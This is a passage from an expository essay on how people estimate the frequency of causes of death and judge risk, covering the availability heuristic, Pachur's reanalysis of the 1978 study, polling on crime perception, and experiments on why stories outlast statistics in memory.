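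What people know about deaths at their own age may also bias their judgments. *YOLO*, by Heimer, Myrseth and Schoenle, reports a survey of people's expectations about their own survival. Younger people overestimated their chance of dying soon, while older people overestimated their chance of living a long time. The paper attributes both errors to giving too much weight to the causes of death that are most salient at a given age. If this is right, salient deaths distort perceived personal risk, a different quantity from the national totals in the 1978 study.

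### The 2024 reanalysis

Pachur (2024), in *The perception of dramatic risks*, ran the test missing from the 1978 article and checked whether the result held up in other datasets. Pachur screened 816 articles that had cited the original and found only two that had collected both frequency estimates and a measure of media coverage for at least half of the 41 causes. These were a German study from 2005 with 45 participants and a Swiss study from 2012 with 85. The original data, from 74 participants, made a third dataset.

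Pachur classified 22 of the causes as dramatic and 17 as undramatic, based on remarks in the 1978 article and in Combs and Slovic's newspaper study. Pachur left out suicide and pregnancy because neither text described them. As an independent check, 250 Americans rated how dramatic each of the 41 causes was on a scale from 1 to 9, and their ratings largely matched the classification.

The next step was to turn everything into ranks. A cause's relative rank is

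(rank − 1) ÷ (number of causes − 1)

so the rarest cause scores 0 and the most common scores 1. The distortion in people's estimates is the rank by estimated deaths minus the rank by actual deaths, and Pachur calculated the distortion in coverage the same way. Compression leaves the order of the causes unchanged, so ranks remove most of it and isolate errors about particular causes. Pachur then tested whether drama predicted the distortion, holding a cause's actual rank constant.

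The test gives a Bayes factor, which compares how probable the data are with and without an effect of drama. A factor of 8 means the data are eight times as probable if drama has an effect, and a factor of 0.2 means they are five times as probable if it doesn't.

| Dataset | Participants | Bayes factor, coverage | Bayes factor, estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1978 | 74 | 747 | 8.2 |
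| Germany, 2005 | 45 | 1.9 | 0.22 |
| Switzerland, 2012 | 85 | 15,941 | 0.22 |
| All three | 204 | 2,430 | 0.137 |

The skew in media coverage held up. The German result looks weak in the table, but rises to 62 when the 250 people's ratings replace the two categories. The skew in people's estimates appeared only in the 1978 data. Across all three datasets, the evidence was about seven to one against any difference in estimates between dramatic and undramatic causes.

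All three studies also had some measure of how many deaths from each cause people knew of in their own social circles. Pachur found that causes that ranked high on this measure also ranked high in people's estimates, even after allowing for actual deaths and media coverage (a Bayes factor of about 120). Media coverage had no such link across the three datasets (a Bayes factor of 0.17). Pachur interprets this to mean that people can tell deaths they know of personally from deaths they have read about, and discount the second kind when they estimate frequencies. These correlations don't show how people recall such cases and turn them into a number.

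### How far to trust it

This result is tentative. The samples are small, and the number of causes of death is an even tighter limit than the number of participants. The analysis compares causes, so each dataset supplies about 40 data points however many people took part, and a small effect could easily go undetected. On Pachur's own scale, 0.137 is moderate evidence for the absence of an effect.

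Ranks can also obscure large errors. Heart disease was the second most common of the 41 causes in 1978, but people's estimates put it fifth. Its distortion on the rank scale is therefore three places out of 40, or −0.075, although people underestimated the number of deaths 28-fold. Similarly, heavy coverage of murders could lead everyone to double their estimate of homicides without changing homicide's rank. Pachur acknowledges that ranks cannot reflect such changes, but points out that they were sensitive enough to detect an effect in the 1978 data.

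Pachur's sorting of the causes may have made the 1978 effect look larger than it was. It relied partly on a remark that the most overestimated causes "are all sensational events" and another that described the underestimated ones as undramatic. So some causes counted as dramatic partly because people in the 1978 study had overestimated them. The separate drama ratings avoid this circularity, and using them lowers the 1978 Bayes factor only from 8.2 to 6.2. The original finding was therefore probably real for that sample, but we still need to explain why later samples don't show it.

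Averages can hide differences between people, and the individual answers from 1978 are not available. The German and Swiss researchers, however, analysed each participant separately and reached similar conclusions. The social-circle finding is harder to interpret because participants in the Swiss study both estimated the national totals and recalled deaths among people they knew. Someone who believes a disease is common may search their memory harder for cases of it.

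Pachur widened the search to studies that had collected estimates but no media measure, which brought the total to 11 datasets. Sorting causes into two categories gave no clear effect. Drama ratings had a small positive effect of 0.034, with an interval from 0.007 to 0.062 that excludes zero, but the Bayes factor was 0.67, which is inconclusive. These results can differ because the interval gives the plausible sizes of an effect, assuming there is one, while the Bayes factor also penalises a model for allowing large effects that the data don't show. The same ratings predicted distortion in media coverage with a coefficient of 0.145 in the three main datasets, more than four times as large. The results are compatible with a small tendency to overrate dramatic causes, but not with one as large as the media skew.

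In Hakes and Viscusi's survey, one of the 11, the results for individual causes are mixed. Respondents estimated 23,000 homicides, very close to the true 24,614, but only 1,279 deaths from accidental falls when there were 12,313. That difference looks like an effect of drama, but they also estimated about three quarters of the true number for asthma, drowning and fire, even though asthma is less dramatic than the other two.

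None of these studies included plane crashes or terrorism, because Lichtenstein and colleagues left out causes whose death tolls vary widely from year to year. Plane crashes and terrorism are among the causes of death that get the most coverage relative to their numbers. Pachur's result is good evidence against a general rule that drama inflates estimates, but it provides little evidence about the rare, heavily publicised disasters that people usually have in mind when they state the rule.

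### Worry, and whether things are getting worse

These findings are about how common people think different causes of death are. Pachur leaves open whether news coverage makes people more concerned about a risk, and the older studies Pachur cites had conflicting results. One from 1986 found that Americans and Hungarians rated risks differently in ways that matched their countries' news. Another followed people over time and found that their perception of risks did not change along with the coverage.

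People can overestimate how many deaths a cause produces and still think it unlikely to kill them. In the British survey reported in *Perceptions of control over different causes of death*, 1,463 adults divided 100 avoidable deaths among seven groups of causes and assigned far too many to drugs and alcohol. When asked how likely each of 20 causes was to kill them personally, they rated drugs the least likely.

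Pollsters have collected more data about worry over crime than over any other subject. Pew Research Center's *The link between local news coverage and Americans’ perceptions of crime* describes a 2024 survey of 5,146 American adults. People who often got local crime news were about three times as likely to be highly concerned about crime as those who rarely or never did. Among people who sometimes got it, 19 percent were highly concerned, a share between those of the other two groups.

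Worried people may follow crime news more closely, as Pew Research Center's *Americans’ Experiences With Local Crime News* (2024) points out. Pew interviewed everyone once, in the same week, so the survey cannot show whether the worry or the closer attention to news came first. People also hear about crime from each other. In the same survey, 71 percent said they often or sometimes heard about local crime from friends, family and neighbours, and 70 percent from local news outlets, though some of what friends pass on will have come from the news. Most crime also kills nobody, so worry about crime is at best a rough measure of worry about murder.

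The Council on Criminal Justice's *Perception and Reality* distinguishes fear of crime, which it treats as a reaction to feeling personally vulnerable, from beliefs about whether crime has risen. Someone can know that murder is rare and believe that it is becoming more common without fearing for their own safety.

Americans often believe that crime is rising when it is falling. In 23 of the 27 surveys that Gallup had run since 1993, at least 60 percent said that there was more crime in the country than a year earlier, according to Pew Research Center. The violent crime rate fell by nearly half over that period. News coverage of violence may well contribute to this misperception.

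Political loyalty is a strong rival explanation. Gallup found in October 2024, under a Democratic president, that 90 percent of Republicans and 29 percent of Democrats thought crime had risen. According to The Marshall Project (2025), Republicans were also more likely to see crime rising under Obama and Biden than under Bush and Trump, and Democrats showed the reverse. Asher (2026), in *Americans’ Perceptions Of Crime Are Starting to Reflect Reality*, reports that by November 2026, with Trump in office again, the Republican figure had dropped to 35 percent and the Democratic figure had risen to 45 percent. Crime was falling quickly in 2025, but that alone cannot explain why the two parties' answers moved in opposite directions. News could explain it only if each party's preferred outlets changed their coverage in opposite ways. That is possible, so it is hard to separate the effects of party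 and news in these polls.

People are also much more pessimistic about crime in the country than about crime where they live. Gallup's *Crime in U.S. Seen as Less Serious for Second Straight Year* (2025) found that 49 percent of Americans thought national crime had increased, while 30 percent thought crime in their own area had. Gallup's *Exploring the Local Positivity Bias in Crime Perceptions* reports an average gap of 43 percentage points since 2000 in how serious people think the problem is. People may judge their neighbourhood from experience and the country from headlines, which would fit Pachur's idea that people trust what they know directly. It is equally possible that they like to think well of the place they chose to live. A stronger test would randomly assign people to see more or less crime news for some months, and ask them separately how many murders there are, whether the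 number is rising and how worried they feel.

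## How does ease of recall become a judgement of frequency?

Few people have looked up how many Americans die in house fires each year, but most will give a number if asked. The best-known explanation for these guesses is the availability heuristic, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman proposed in *Availability* (1973). Five years later, Lichtenstein and colleagues used it to explain the errors in people's estimates of death tolls.

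For house fires, the process would go like this:

1. Someone faces a question about frequency and doesn't know the answer.
2. They search their memory for deaths in house fires, or get a feeling for how such a search would go.
3. They notice how easily the deaths come to mind, or how many they can find.
4. They turn that impression into an answer, giving a higher number if the search went well.

People can quickly tell how much they would be able to recall without finishing the search, just as they can see that a puzzle looks hard without solving it. To check this, Tversky and Kahneman gave 28 people seven seconds to guess how many members of a category, such as flowers or Russian novelists, they could name in two minutes. For other categories, the same people listed the members without guessing first. Across 16 categories, the average guess and the average number listed had a correlation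 of 0.93.

### When the shortcut works and when it misleads

Repetition strengthens memory, so people usually find it easier to think of common things than rare ones. People using the availability heuristic infer that something is common when examples of it come to mind easily. This inference is usually sensible, but it goes wrong when something other than frequency has made the examples easy to remember.

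Tversky and Kahneman describe a clinician who wonders whether a depressed patient will attempt suicide. Depressed patients who attempted suicide are much easier to remember than those who didn't, so the clinician may compare the new patient only with the first group and forget that most depressed patients never make an attempt. The heuristic can also make people complacent. Tversky and Kahneman quote a 1962 study of flood plains by Robert Kates, which found that people there treated the floods they had recently lived through as the worst they needed to worry about.

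Their best experimental evidence comes from recorded lists naming 39 well-known people, 19 of one sex and 20 of the other, in which the smaller group was more famous. One list had 19 very famous women, such as Elizabeth Taylor, and 20 less famous men. Of 99 people who heard a list and said whether it had more men or more women, 80 wrongly chose the sex with the more famous names. Another 86 people tried to write down the names and on average recalled 12.3 of the 19 more famous ones and 8.4 of the 20 others.

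This is good evidence that memorable examples can distort judgements of frequency, because everyone heard the same list and fame was the main difference between the two groups of names. But nobody could easily tell 19 names from 20 by ear, so even a weak bias would have led most people to the wrong answer. The result therefore doesn't show how strong the bias is, or whether vivid memories could hide a 20-fold difference between two causes of death.

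Tversky and Kahneman are also the source of the much-repeated example of a driver who passes an overturned car and for a while thinks a crash more likely. They offered this as something many readers must have noticed in themselves, and did not test it in an experiment.

### The letter experiment

In another experiment, Tversky and Kahneman asked 152 people whether each of five letters (K, L, N, R and V) appears more often as the first or the third letter of English words. All five are more common in third place. But 105 people chose first place for most of the letters, and the median estimate for every letter was that it came first twice as often as third. The researchers' explanation was that words starting with K are much easier to think of than words with K in third place.

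Another possible explanation is that people simply assumed consonants tend to come first. That assumption is right for most consonants. But by the word count that Tversky and Kahneman used, eight consonants are more common in third place than in first, and all five letters in the experiment came from those eight, so the assumption would have given the wrong answer for each of them.

Sedlmeier, Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1998), in *Are Judgments of the Positional Frequencies of Letters Systematically Biased*, tested two precise versions of the availability hypothesis against two rivals. One rival was that people know roughly where vowels and consonants go as classes, and the other was that people keep track of individual letters but give estimates that are too close to the average. Their experiments gave little evidence that people misjudge letter positions because words are hard to retrieve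 by their third letter. The original answers were still wrong, but they only weakly support the availability heuristic.

### Ease or number

The names experiment doesn't show whether people judged frequency by the feeling of ease or by the number of names they recalled, because they found the famous names easier to recall and also recalled more of them. *The Availability Heuristic Revisited* makes the same criticism of the letter experiment.

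If people judge frequency by how easily they recall deaths, one horrifying death that comes to mind at once could raise their estimate as much as a dozen deaths that take some effort to recall. But a vivid death would count no more than any other if they go by the number of deaths they recall.

*Ease of Retrieval as Information* (Schwarz, Bless and colleagues, 1991) tested whether people judge by how easily examples come to mind or by how many they recall. The researchers asked people to describe either six or twelve occasions on which they had behaved assertively, and then to rate how assertive they were. Six examples are easy to find and twelve are hard. People who listed twelve rated themselves as less assertive than people who listed six, even though they had more evidence of their assertiveness. They had apparently reasoned that if examples were so hard to find, they couldn't be very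 assertive. In another experiment, the researchers led people to blame the difficulty on background music. As Winkielman, Schwarz and Belli (1998) explain, those people relied instead on the number of examples, and rated themselves as more assertive after twelve than after six.

Many researchers took up the design. *Does Ease Mediate the Ease-of-Retrieval Effect?* (Weingarten and Hutchinson, 2017) combined 582 results from 263 studies. In experiments that followed the original design and asked about the same thing people had just recalled, the average correlation between the number of examples requested and the judgement was 0.25, equivalent to a medium-sized difference of roughly half a standard deviation. People's reported feeling of ease accounted for about half of this effect. Widening the gap between "few" and "many" examples made little difference, which is hard to reconcile with the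 theory because a wider gap should produce a bigger contrast in ease.

Weingarten and Hutchinson also found signs of publication bias, the tendency of journals and researchers to publish positive results rather than other results. Small studies reported larger effects than big ones, and published studies reported larger effects than unpublished ones. One correction method lowered the correlation to 0.16. Another gave 0.10 or 0.19, depending on how they modelled the bias, and they preferred 0.19. They concluded that the effect is real but up to a third smaller than it appears.

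Replication Index's *Why Are Ease of Retrieval Effects so Hard to Replicate?* (2021), a blog post that reanalyses the same data, argues that no effect remains. Seven of the results came from fewer than ten people each, but they strongly influenced the corrected estimate because the analysis weighted every study equally. Weighting the studies by sample size reduced the estimate to 0.006. The post also describes a new analysis of 128 published tests, 83 percent of which were statistically significant. The pattern of results suggested that only about 8 percent of all the tests ever run would have been significant.

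Methods for correcting publication bias are all somewhat unreliable, so large new experiments are better evidence than either analysis. Yeager and colleagues repeated the assertiveness experiment with 1,325 people in 2019, according to Replication Index, and found no significant effect. *Investigating the ease-of-retrieval effect in an eyewitness context* (2021) reports another failed replication with 661 people, along with three studies in which ease did not change how confident eyewitnesses were. In three of those four studies, people found the longer task harder but didn't use that difficulty in their judgements. Ingendahl, Höhs and Pulm (2025), in *Ease of Retrieval in Evaluative Conditioning*, got the same result in two preregistered experiments with 392 people on how far people come to like things they have seen paired with something pleasant.

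So the feeling of ease probably has little or no effect on how assertive people think they are. It could still affect estimates of death tolls, because most people have had decades to form an opinion of their own character but have never thought about how many people die of asthma. According to Replication Index, some of the stronger results in the literature concern unfamiliar judgements like this, such as how expensive a shop is, and need preregistered replications.

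### Four ways to judge which risk kills more

In *Judgments of Risk Frequencies* (2005), Hertwig, Pachur and Kurzenhäuser complained that researchers usually used availability to explain results after the fact, without deriving predictions from it. They specified four mechanisms precisely enough to predict what percentage of people would choose each cause of death in a pair, and compared the predictions with what people in Germany chose.

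| Mechanism | What people would rely on | Average error of prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Availability by recall | Number of cases they remember in their social circle | 19.8 points |
| Regressed frequency | A roughly accurate sense of each frequency, pulled towards the average | 20.5 points |
| Fluency | How often they have come across the name of the risk | 26.6 points |
| Risk category | The average for the type of risk, such as diseases or natural hazards | 29.2 points |

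(The errors are root-mean-square differences, in percentage points, between the predicted and actual choices in the first two studies.)

To get the predictions for recall, they asked a separate group how many people in their social circle had died of each cause and added up the answers. They then used a simple rule for any pair of causes A and B:

share choosing A = cases recalled of A ÷ (cases recalled of A + cases recalled of B)

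If people recalled 30 deaths from A and 10 from B, the rule predicts that 75 percent will choose A. For fluency, the researchers used the same formula with the number of times each risk appeared in a large archive of German newspapers. In a second study, they measured fluency by how fast a person recognised the name of the disease. For regressed frequency, they moved the true figures a tenth of the way towards the average of the set.

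In the first study, 110 students compared pairs drawn from the 41 causes of death in the 1978 experiments, from a set of cancers, or from a set of infectious diseases. For the cancers and infections, they judged which had more new cases a year. They chose correctly in 71 percent of the pairs from the 1978 list, 68 percent of the cancer pairs and 81 percent of the infection pairs. Another 80 students judged every possible pair of 24 cancers or 24 infections and got about 62 percent right. Paying students for accurate answers made no difference.

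Recall and regressed frequency did equally well overall, but they succeeded on different pairs. In 199 of the 736 pairs, most people chose the less common risk. Regressed frequency can't predict such a mistake, because moving two numbers towards an average never changes which is larger. Recall predicted 162 of these mistakes, but it also predicted mistakes in 74 pairs where most people chose correctly.

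Among the cancers in the second study, recall matched 78 percent of the choices it could predict, compared with 70 percent for fluency and 63 percent for regressed frequency. But recall could predict a choice for only 24 percent of all the pairs in that study, because most people knew nobody who had had either disease. Regressed frequency did better for infections, where it best described 17 of the 26 people the researchers could classify. Hertwig and colleagues concluded that people switch between several strategies, for example when they can't think of anyone they know who had a disease.

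The regressed-frequency account explains less than its score suggests. It assumes that people know the frequencies roughly, which is a large part of what needed explaining, and doesn't specify where they learned them.

As part of their 1978 explanation, Lichtenstein and colleagues suggested that compression arises because people recall about as many cases of a rare cause as of a common one. Hertwig and colleagues' participants, however, recalled many more cases of the common causes. For the causes on the 1978 list, the rank correlation between recalled cases and actual deaths was 0.77. That figure pools the memories of 40 people, and any one person's circle is a much noisier guide to how common each cause is.

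### Personal deaths and reported deaths

Recall did well in these experiments when the researchers counted only deaths and illnesses in people's social circles. Hertwig and colleagues contrast these circles with a "virtual circle" of people whose deaths someone knows about only from the media. Even perfect recall from the virtual circle can mislead, because editors select which deaths get into it. Newspaper mentions were a worse guide than recalled cases to how common the diseases were, with rank correlations of 0.44 against 0.61 for cancers and 0.23 against 0.43 for infections. For the 1978 list the two were nearly equal, at 0.74 and 0.77.

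Pachur, Hertwig and Steinmann (2012) compared availability with the affect heuristic, judging a risk by the feelings it arouses. Pachur later used their Swiss data in the 2024 reanalysis. Recall from people's social circles best explained their judgements overall, and encounters with risks in the media mattered very little. Feelings had relatively more influence when people judged how risky something seemed, or how much society should spend to prevent a death from it, than when they estimated how many people die from it. This is what we would expect if judgements of frequency and concern draw partly on different information.

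Those were only correlations, but *How do People Judge Risk?* (2021) reports an experiment with 143 people. They thought of fewer or more deaths among people they knew, and saw images that varied how emotionally affecting the risks were. Thinking of more deaths led to higher estimates of mortality, regardless of feelings, media coverage or how long people searched their memories. It also changed people's feelings, which affected their judgements.

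The result suggests that people judged frequency by how many examples they recalled rather than how easily they recalled them. Recalling more examples is harder, so people who relied on ease should have given lower estimates. But asking people to think of several deaths from a cause may itself hint that the cause is common, just as a starting number of 50,000 raises estimates. The experiment had only 143 participants, so it needs repeating before we can rely on it much.

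### An example: cancer and tornadoes

Suppose an American knows 200 people well enough to hear how they died. Over the past five years, two of them have died of cancer and none in a tornado. From five years of news, the same person remembers 30 people killed by tornadoes and six well-known people who died of cancer. Which kills more Americans? Under Hertwig and colleagues' rule, the chance of answering "cancer" depends on which memories count:

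| Memories counted | Cancer | Tornadoes | Chance of answering "cancer" |
|---|---|---|---|
| People they know | 2 | 0 | 100% |
| People in the news | 6 | 30 | 17% |
| Both, with equal weight | 8 | 30 | 21% |
| Both, with news deaths at a fiftieth of the weight | 2.12 | 0.6 | 78% |

The two causes tie if a death in the news counts one-twelfth as much as an acquaintance's death. If people give news deaths less weight than that, as Pachur's results suggest they might, this person will probably answer correctly despite five years of tornado footage. Someone who judged by ease of recall could still answer "tornadoes" if the footage comes to mind faster than the two funerals.

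Giving an actual number is harder because, as Hertwig and colleagues point out, nobody can turn a count of dead acquaintances into a national estimate without working out how their social circle compares with the population. Two cancer deaths among 200 acquaintances in five years is a rate of two per thousand people per year, or 680,000 deaths a year in a country of 340 million. That is close to the true figure of a little over 600,000, but one more or one fewer cancer death in the circle would have changed the estimate by 340,000.

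For tornadoes, the social circle gives an estimate of zero, which is nearly useless. The 1978 study put tornado deaths at about 90 a year, and at that rate only one person in several thousand would have lost someone from a circle of that size within five years. The 30 deaths remembered from the news could give almost any estimate. Someone who took them as a complete national count would estimate six deaths a year, which is far too few, while someone who treated them like deaths among acquaintances would estimate ten million, over three times the number of Americans who die each year of all causes. Nobody would give that second answer, so people must scale their memories somehow or check the result against other knowledge, but none of these experiments shows how.

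Personal memory is least useful for the rarest dangers. Almost nobody knows a victim of a tornado, a terrorist attack or an airline crash, so people asked which of these kills the most have no cases of their own to count. News may have much more influence on these judgements than on a comparison of cancer with diabetes, even if people discount it when they have better evidence.

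## Why do stories of single deaths outlast statistics?

Someone who has read about a plane crash and seen the airline death rate can use the rate only if they remember it when they think about flying. In *Stories, Statistics, and Memory*, the economists Graeber, Roth and Zimmermann (2024) found that a statistic's effect on people's beliefs fell by 73 percent within a day, while a story's effect fell by only 32 percent. Their stories were about products, though, not deaths.

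### The product-review experiment

Participants estimated the probability that a randomly chosen review was positive for each of three hypothetical products, such as a restaurant. The researchers told them that every possible number of positive reviews was equally likely, so the best answer without further information was 50 percent.

Each person then received a statistic about one product, a story about another and nothing about the third. A typical statistic was that 4 out of 13 randomly chosen reviews were positive. A story reported a single review, with six or seven sentences about the reviewer's experience. In one, a customer named Justin was served stale fish and had a rude waiter.

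Participants gave their estimates straight after receiving the information and again a day later, and they knew in advance that it would matter on both days. For one participant in ten, the researchers picked one answer and paid out $30 with a probability, in percent, of

100 − (answer − outcome)² ÷ 100

where the outcome is 100 if the chosen review was positive and 0 if it was negative. This rule rewards honest answers. Someone who believes the probability is 70 percent has a 79 percent chance of the prize if they say 70, but only a 75 percent chance if they say 50 and a 70 percent chance if they say 100.

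Participants learned nothing new about the products between the two sessions, so any change in their answers had to come from memory. These are the results for the 985 people who completed both and whom the researchers kept in their analysis:

| | Story | Statistic |
|---|---|---|
| Average shift from 50 percent, at once | 18.3 points | 20.6 points |
| Average shift, a day later | 12.3 points | 5.6 points |
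| Share of the effect lost | 32% | 73% |
| People who correctly recalled what they had learned | 61% | 27% |

(The shifts and recall rates come from an earlier draft, Graeber, Roth and Zimmermann (2022), which put the loss for stories at 33 percent.)

People's first answers were sensible. The correct average shift in belief was 22.0 points for the statistics and 18.7 for the stories, counting only the rating in each story. A day later, a single review shifted beliefs more than twice as much as a sample of many reviews.

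People counted as recalling correctly if they remembered whether they had seen a story or a statistic and whether it was positive or negative. By that standard, 73 percent failed for statistics and 39 percent for stories. Those who failed went back to answers of about 50 percent, where they had started, while those who succeeded gave nearly the same answers as the day before. If everyone either remembers the information or returns to their starting point, the average effect shrinks by the share of people who forget, which is why the effect of statistics also shrank by 73 percent. Only 7 percent could reproduce the exact statistic, whereas 45 percent mentioned details of the story unprompted.

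One of the researchers' exclusion rules may have slightly exaggerated how much the effect of statistics faded. They dropped people whose first answer moved in the wrong direction after a statistic, which raised the average first shift, and they had no such rule for stories.

A larger problem is that the result is hard to apply to deaths. Nobody had earlier beliefs about the invented products, so people who forgot a statistic returned to 50 percent. Someone who forgets the airline death rate returns to what they thought of flying before, which may be roughly right or may come from years of crash coverage. A bad meal is also a much milder event than a death. Recall was lower for stories with neutral details than for one-sided ones (49 percent against 61), so strong feelings about a death might make its story last even longer, but the experiment can't show that.

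The experiment also followed the effect for only a day. Stories lost a third of their effect in that time, and the experiment didn't measure how much would be left after a year. The effect might keep fading, just as demand for flood insurance rises after a flood and then falls. In a column republished by RIETI, a Japanese economic research institute, the three economists apply their findings to news coverage, which often relies on individual cases, but they are extrapolating from product reviews.

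### How similar memories interfere

To explain the gap, Graeber and colleagues use a model in which a question acts as a cue that brings similar memories to mind. The memory that answers the question competes with others that resemble it but are irrelevant. Psychologists call this competition interference. In the model, if similarity runs from 0 to 1,

chance of recalling the right memory = 1 ÷ (1 + total similarity of the other memories to it)

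Suppose someone has learned about three products, with similarities between memories invented for illustration. If the memory of a statistic has a similarity of 0.8 to each of the other two memories, the chance of recalling it is 1 ÷ (1 + 0.8 + 0.8), or 38 percent. A story has details that the other memories lack, so its similarity to them might be only 0.2, which raises the chance of recall to 71 percent. With six products, the chances fall to 20 percent for the statistic and 50 percent for the story. In the model, people who retrieve the wrong memory notice that it is irrelevant and return to their starting belief. The model also allows people to remember the exact figure without this search, but few participants seem to have done so.

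The researchers tested the model by changing how much interference people faced. In an experiment, 1,018 people each judged one, three or six products. With one product, statistics lasted about as well as stories. With more products, statistics faded much faster and stories only a little faster. For people with six products, the three extra products came with no information, so their additional loss compared with people who had three came from having more similar questions to keep apart.

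Stories can interfere with each other too. In another experiment, everyone read a positive story about the interior of a bar, along with negative stories about a café and a restaurant. When the negative stories covered service and food, 47 percent of people correctly recalled the bar review a day later. When the negative stories were about interiors too, only 37 percent did, and the bar story's remaining effect on beliefs was 1.3 points instead of 4.4. Giving the products similar names, such as Restaurant A, B and C, made both stories and statistics fade faster.

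Under the model, a statistic should also last longer if people attach details to it, even invented ones. To test this, the researchers asked some participants to imagine and write down a typical review when they received a statistic or a bare rating. The exercise gave them no new information and hardly changed their first answers. A day later, however, their beliefs were still 7.3 points from the starting point, compared with 5.4 for people who had not done the exercise, and 43 percent recalled the information correctly, compared with 33 percent. The effect was still much smaller than the 12.3 points that stories kept in the main experiment.

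It is less clear whether a story lasts longer when its content fits the question. In the 2022 draft, making the bar story less specific to bars lowered recall from 47 to 40 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. The less specific story's effect on beliefs also faded less than the original's. But the published version concludes that a closer fit improves recall.

These results suggest why a death rate is hard to remember. A reader who sees that aircraft deaths run at 0.003 per 100 million passenger-miles has probably seen dozens of other rates with many zeros, and has little to tell them apart. A crash with a named pilot and a frozen river is easier to distinguish from other memories. Heavy coverage could make crashes blur together in memory, as the similar stories about interiors did, but this may not make flying seem safer. The competing reviews in the experiment were about other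 products, whereas memories of several crashes all suggest that flying is dangerous.

### From memories to probabilities

Graeber and colleagues' participants had one relevant piece of information per product. A person estimating how many people die in floods has to combine many memories, and Bordalo, Conlon and colleagues (2023), in *Memory and Probability*, propose a model of how they do it. It is a more exact version of the availability heuristic. Someone asked for the share of deaths caused by floods makes two searches of their memory, one for flood deaths and one for deaths from other causes. Each search draws several memories, with those most similar to the thing being searched for most likely to turn up. The person discards the memories that don't fit and calculates

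estimated share = flood deaths found ÷ (flood deaths found + other deaths found)

This can produce a large overestimate even if a person remembers flood deaths in the right proportion. Suppose someone remembers 1,000 deaths, 10 of them in floods, so the true share is 1 percent. Let the similarity of a flood death to the idea "flood" be 1, and that of any other death 0.1. The 10 flood deaths then have a total weight of 10 and the other 990 have a total weight of 99, so a search for flood deaths succeeds on about 9 percent of draws. A search for "other causes" succeeds on almost 100 percent of draws, because nearly all the memories belong in that category. The estimated share is the first success rate divided by the sum of the two, or about 9 ÷ (9 + 100). This is 8 percent, about eight times the true share. If every memory were equally similar to every idea, the same calculation would give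 the correct 1 percent.

In this model, people overestimate a rare cause of death when a question names it and neglect it when the question doesn't. Someone thinking about "other causes of death" probably won't think of botulism, because it has so little in common with a typical death. In their 1978 study, Lichtenstein and colleagues named all 41 causes, so each question was a cue. The model therefore offers another explanation for why people overestimated the rare ones.

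Bordalo and colleagues note that coverage could lead people to remember more plane crashes than diabetes deaths, but they leave this effect out of their main analysis. Including it would predict that people overestimate the most heavily reported causes of death by more than compression alone implies, and Pachur's 2024 reanalysis found no such general pattern. The experiments behind the model were also not about death. Participants saw 40 images and then estimated the probability that a randomly chosen one had some property, and their estimates closely followed what they could recall.

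For *Imagining the Future*, Bordalo, Burro and colleagues asked Americans in 2020 how deadly Covid was, when few people had much experience of it. Older people underestimated their own risk and younger people overestimated theirs. People who had been through more health problems were more pessimistic, even about other people's risk. The researchers argue that people drew on past experiences, including ones unrelated to Covid, to imagine what the disease could do. The paper's 2022 version explains that an experience can also lower perceived risk by interfering with memories that would have made the danger easier to imagine.

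The age pattern only weakly supports this theory, because compression also predicts that the young would overestimate their tiny risk and the old would underestimate their larger one. The result about health problems is stronger evidence, because a person's own illnesses are a reason to expect a worse outcome for themselves but not for strangers. Still, this is a correlation, and anxious people may both report more health problems and expect more deaths.

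### News reports that give both cases and rates

In the product-review experiment, no participant received both a story and a statistic about the same product. News reports often combine the two, and communication researchers have studied which one readers rely on. They call a single case that illustrates a wider problem an exemplar.

Zillmann's encyclopedia article *News Effects* describes an experiment from Gibson and Zillmann's *Exaggerated Versus Representative Exemplification in News Reports* (1994), in which people read a magazine article about carjacking. Some readers were told that fewer than 1 percent of victims died, about 4 percent suffered crippling injuries, about 20 percent had minor injuries and about 75 percent had trivial ones. Others saw only descriptions such as "extremely rare". Each version also vividly described two carjackings in which, depending on the version, the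 victims died, were crippled, had minor injuries or escaped with no real harm. People answered questions either shortly after reading or a week later.

Readers' estimates followed the cases rather than the stated rates. Those who read about two killings grossly overestimated the share of victims who died, and *News Effects* reports that exact percentages did not prevent the error. Their average estimates were still far below the 100 percent death rate in the cases they read. A chart in Zillmann (2020), in *Effects of Danger Exemplification on Risk Perception and Protective Behavior*, plots these averages on a scale that ends at 20 percent. Either the stated rate had some influence or readers already believed that most victims survive.

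The experiment's results over time were mixed, partly because it measured two different things. Readers of the fatal cases rated carjacking a more serious national problem, and that effect was the same after a week. This rating is closer to a measure of concern than of judged frequency. Their overestimate of the harm to victims grew during the week, according to *News Effects*. Forgetting the rates could explain the growth but not the whole error, because readers already overestimated deaths soon after seeing the figures.

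*Effects of exemplification in news reports on the perception of social issues* (1996), by Zillmann and others, tested the same idea with farms in financial trouble instead of deaths. Some articles described only failing farms, while others included successful ones in their true proportion. Readers of the one-sided articles gave the least accurate estimates of how many farms were failing, even though the articles contained correct general information, and the error persisted one or two weeks later. Readers of the balanced selection were the most accurate. So a reporter could use individual cases to teach a base rate by choosing them in proportion. But when fewer than one victim in a hundred dies, two cases chosen this way would almost never include a death.

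Cases can also change how people see their own risk. Aust and Zillmann (1996), in *Effects of Victim Exemplification in Television News on Viewer Perception*, found that viewers thought themselves more likely to become victims after seeing emotional victims in news stories, but not after seeing unemotional ones. *News Effects* describes an experiment in which, two weeks after viewing images of melanoma, people who had seen shocking images rated the danger to themselves higher than people who had seen sanitized ones.

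In a later meta-analysis of three decades of exemplar experiments, researchers found an overall effect, which was largest for judgements about the world, such as estimates of frequency or of public opinion. But many of the studies took several measurements from the same people, and the effect became less robust once the researchers allowed for this. Other psychologists have found conditions in which an abstract base rate outweighs a concrete case. The carjacking result is therefore better read as one strong example than as a general rule.

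### Do stories persuade more at first?

Zillmann's account assumes that cases of danger capture people's attention and then outweigh more abstract information. Many psychologists around 1980 similarly believed that vivid information is more persuasive than dull information. A 1982 review by Shelley Taylor and Suzanne Thompson concluded that laboratory experiments gave this view little support.

In Graeber and colleagues' first measurements, statistics moved beliefs 2.4 points more than stories, which fits Taylor and Thompson's conclusion. The later measurements fit another of Zillmann's claims, that the influence of cases relative to figures increases over time. A story had about nine tenths of a statistic's effect at first and 2.2 times its effect a day later. Both effects shrank, but the story's shrank more slowly, so an experiment that questioned people only once, right after they read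 something, would have missed the story's advantage.

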